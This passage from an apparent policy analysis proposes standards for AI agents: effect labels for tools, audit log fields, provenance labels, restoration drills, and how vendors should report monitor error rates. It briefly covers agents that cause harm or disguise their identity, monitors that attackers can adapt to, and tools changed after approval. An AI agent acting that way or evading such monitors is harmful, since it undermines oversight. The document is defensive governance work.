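The Model Context Protocol (MCP) could carry these fields, since Anthropic notes that tool descriptions in MCP can already mark an action as destructive or irreversible. However, a label is only as reliable as the tool's operator, and Anthropic warns that the operator of a remotely hosted tool can change what the tool does after a company has approved it.

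Standards could already require retry keys, because a tester can send the same payment request twice with the same key and check that only one payment went out. They could also require undo handles for files and databases, where a tester can run the undo and compare the restored records with the originals. For payments and messages, a test can confirm that the service accepts a reversal request, but not that the recipient will cooperate.

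Effect labels need more work, since Waghmare and Sufi's second ratings often differed from their first. A standard could require a label and the assumptions behind it, and require agents to treat unlabelled tools as irreversible. The standard shouldn't let an agent skip approval just because a vendor has labelled its own tool as safe.

### Minimum log fields

SP 800-53 already requires an audit record to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source and outcome, and who or what was involved. An overlay for agents could add the authority behind each action, the exact arguments, the model version and the source of each important value. The October practices similarly call for logs detailed enough to reconstruct an agent's trajectory.

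Most of these fields are ready to standardise. The source of a value is harder to record reliably, so a standard could require it only for a few sensitive fields, such as account numbers, and accept "unknown" elsewhere.

OAuth, a common standard for delegating access between services, has an extension that lets one access token identify both the user and the agent acting for them. OpenTelemetry, an open format for recording software activity, could carry the other fields. NIST is considering an update to its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, to cover data origins and forensic evidence from AI systems.

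An auditor could test the log by choosing payments at random from the bank's records and trying to reconstruct each one from the log. If 5% of payments had missing or unusable entries, a sample of 59 would reveal at least one about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^59). Sampling from the agent's log instead would miss any payments it had failed to record.

### Provenance that survives a transfer

According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, one aim of NIST's identity project is to track the origin of prompts and data. SP 800-53 also has a control for attaching security labels to information that moves between systems. Neither specifies what happens when a language model rewrites the information on the way.

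A standard could fill that gap by applying two rules from the research systems to every transfer: rewriting never makes a value more trusted, and unlabelled data counts as untrusted. MCP messages could carry each value's label as metadata. A company could test this by sending a labelled account number through an email, the agent's memory, the ledger and a second agent, then checking whether the label was still attached at the end.

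Within one company, the experiments with memory firewalls and information-flow control suggest that this is feasible, at least for payments and other sensitive actions. Between companies, the receiver also has to decide whether to believe the sender's labels. A digital signature can prove that Harlow's system attached a label, but not that the label is correct. Anthropic writes that there is no established way to verify what one agent passes to another, and NIST's identity project doesn't currently cover outside agents from untrusted sources. It is therefore too early for a general requirement between companies.

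### Restoration tests

No agent can undo everything, but a company can test what its agent can undo. A restoration standard could require a drill each year and after major changes, with fixed conditions for passing:

- The agent makes no payment twice.
- No approval from before the rollback works again.
- The false information is gone from memory and every summary.
- Staff have listed every effect they couldn't reverse.

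SP 800-53 already has controls for testing recovery plans, making backups and restoring systems after a failure, including systems that process transactions. An agent overlay could extend these controls to memory, approvals and effects on outside services without requiring a new protocol.

The October practices suggest replaying an incident to check that the strengthened controls would have caught it. Feeding the recorded actions to a monitor tests the monitor, but doesn't show whether the agent would behave differently. Running the agent again does test its behaviour, but one good result proves little because the same agent can act differently each time. If it still had a 10% chance of repeating the error on each run, it would take 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

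ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a NIST workshop where participants warned that varying outputs make incidents hard to reproduce, and that isolating one machine may not stop an agent with access to several services. A drill should therefore include cancelling the agent's access to every service and checking that each one now blocks the agent.

### Monitor error rates

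A vendor that claims its monitor catches 90% of harmful runs has left out most of what a buyer needs. A standard report could state:

- whether the rates apply to tool calls or whole runs
- how many harmful and harmless cases the vendor tested
- the share of each that the monitor got wrong
- how often harm is likely to occur in the buyer's setting
- how many true and false alerts to expect each day
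- whether attackers could adapt to the monitor

One laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to Lebanon24. Across those runs, a monitor that caught 90% of incidents and wrongly flagged 1% of other runs would catch five or six incidents and raise about 1,410 false alarms, so roughly one alert in 260 would be correct. The laboratory may also have missed some incidents, so a report should give a range of plausible incident rates.

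The calculation is simple enough to require now, and vendors could publish it in their ordinary product documentation. Setting a pass mark would be premature. Anthropic says that existing security tests examine models in isolation, under conditions unlike real deployments, and that there is no agreed way to measure improvement. Until better tests exist, a monitor could pass by doing well on an easy benchmark.

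### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

NIST mostly prefers to extend its existing guidance. In a blog post on agent identity, it argues that many of the problems are the same ones that have troubled identity systems for decades. Mondaq's *NIST Issues Preliminary Draft Of Cyber AI Profile* explains that the Cyber AI Profile, NIST's draft guidance on AI and cybersecurity, fits AI risks into the agency's existing framework, so a company doesn't need a separate security programme for AI.

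This approach works for most of the proposals above, because logging, access control and recovery testing already have controls that an agent overlay could adapt. NIST would still need new terms for an authorised agent that does harm, and for information whose origin changes as a model rewrites it. If it stretches old terms to cover these cases, two companies could report the same event differently, or not report it at all.

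Existing identity systems may also be a weaker base than they appear. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that people expect more detailed results from these systems than current deployments provide. A rule that only requires OAuth could leave a company with a valid token that gives the agent far too much access.

### Voluntary guidance or legal duties

Anthropic wants the government to focus on definitions, measurement and sharing information, and warns against mandating particular designs. It argues that large customers already demand security before they buy agents for sensitive work. It also says companies adopted MCP within months of its release in late 2024, faster than any formal standards process could have moved. Anthropic developed MCP and sells agents, so it benefits from this approach. It concedes that the market currently rewards tool makers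 for releasing products fast and connecting them widely, and that security habits lag behind.

Anthropic's warning about designs is still well founded. A rule requiring a person to approve every command would have seemed prudent before Anthropic's own test, in which an automated checker caught far more dangerous commands than people did. Rules should therefore specify a testable result, such as "a repeated request causes one payment", and let companies choose how to achieve it.

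Customer demand does the least to protect people who never chose to use the agent. Harlow can't negotiate the security of its customer's software, and the Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic. A duty to notify affected outsiders promptly would help them without requiring anyone to settle on a technical design. OpenAI was slow to notify Services Australia, which shows what can happen when the laboratory decides the timing.

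Voluntary guidance can gain legal weight even if no legislature acts. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October practices to become a benchmark for whether a developer or deployer behaved reasonably, and the new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance forms and lawsuits. They also warn that preserving reasoning records and rejected tool calls may conflict with privacy rules that require companies to delete data. A logging standard should therefore specify how long to keep each kind of record.

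Anthropic supports identifying agents to the websites they visit, but fears that companies between agents and websites will use the information to block agents or charge them fees. Developers who identify their agents would then be worse off than those who disguise them. A standard could reduce this risk by letting each website set its own policy, although websites could still refuse agents.

The burden on small firms depends largely on who does the work. Classifying 600 tool fields at five minutes each takes 50 hours. If 1,000 customers each classify the same tools, they spend 50,000 hours in total, and many will make mistakes. Tool vendors could instead write the effect labels and undo instructions once, leaving each customer to decide which of its own sources to trust and which losses it can accept. Requirements could also increase with an agent's access. An agent that only drafts invoices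 would need a basic log, while one that sends payments would also need retry keys and a yearly restoration test.
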